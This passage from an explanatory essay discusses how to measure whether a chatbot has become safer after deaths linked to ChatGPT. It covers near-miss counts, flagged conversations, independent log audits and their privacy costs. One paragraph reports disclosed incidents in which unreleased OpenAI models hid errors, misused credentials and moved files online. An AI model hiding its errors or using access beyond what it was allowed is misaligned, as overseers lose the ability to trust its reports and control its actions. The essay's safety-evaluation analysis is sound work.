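If a company retires a model only because few people use it, as OpenAI said it did with GPT-4o, it has no particular reason to check the successor for the same fault.

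Nelson's family has asked the court to make OpenAI pause ChatGPT Health, a newer product, until independent safety reviews are complete, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose*. This condition does not depend on the version, which is somewhat reasonable because a newer product can inherit a fault from an older one. But the request would be stronger with evidence that ChatGPT Health gives similar advice.

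### What to count instead of deaths

Deaths are too rare to judge a version by, so a company has to count more common events. The best candidate is the near miss, in which the fault occurs but nobody suffers severe harm. For a chatbot, this could be a reply that a clinician confirms was dangerous.

Counting near misses greatly shortens the wait. The imaginary chatbot used to give three dangerous replies a week. One week without any would be as persuasive as three years without a death if the old rate had been one death a year. If reviewers caught only a third of the dangerous replies, they would need three weeks without finding one. But this would show only that the replies had improved. If the remedy removed blatant instructions but left subtler encouragement that reviewers miss, the count could fall to zero while people kept dying.

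OpenAI has begun to report a different kind of near miss. In September 2026, it disclosed six safety incidents and introduced a process for reporting such problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The incidents involved unreleased models that hid errors, misused credentials or moved files online (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). A similar process for dangerous replies to users would be more useful for deciding whether a restart had worked.

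Software can easily count flagged conversations, but the count changes whenever engineers adjust the filter. Counting referrals to crisis services is no more reliable, since ChatGPT repeatedly urged Adam Raine to seek help and he still died by suicide. A low number of alerts to parents can also mislead, because a company could mistake a broken alert system for an improvement in safety. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that found these alerts did not work as intended.

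| Measure | Time before it is informative | Privacy cost | Link to severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed dangerous replies | Weeks | Reviewers read flagged conversations | Moderate, since nobody knows how many lead to harm |
| Flagged conversations or crisis referrals | Days | Low if software does the counting | Weak |
| Independent audit of logs | Weeks to months | Outsiders read private conversations | Moderate, and it can find what filters miss |
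| Matching accounts with death records | Months to years | Very high, since it requires names | Strong for deaths, weak for their cause |

An independent audit is the best check on the company's counts, if the auditors choose the conversations and read some that the filters did not flag. The sample affects how many dangerous replies an audit can rule out. If auditors read 3,000 random conversations and found no dangerous replies, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000, or a million dangerous replies in a billion conversations. If they instead read 3,000 of the imaginary chatbot's 750,000 crisis conversations and found none, there could be no more than about 750 dangerous replies among those crisis conversations.

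The more informative sample is also more intrusive, because it contains what people wrote when they were most distressed. Removing names helps, but the details of a conversation that runs for months can still identify someone. Some users may stop confiding in the chatbot if they learn that strangers could read what they write, and those who have told nobody else would lose the most. A company could ask users for permission to include their conversations in audits, though those who agree may differ from those who refuse. Auditors could also work inside the company's systems without taking copies, and use software to narrow the sample before anyone reads it.
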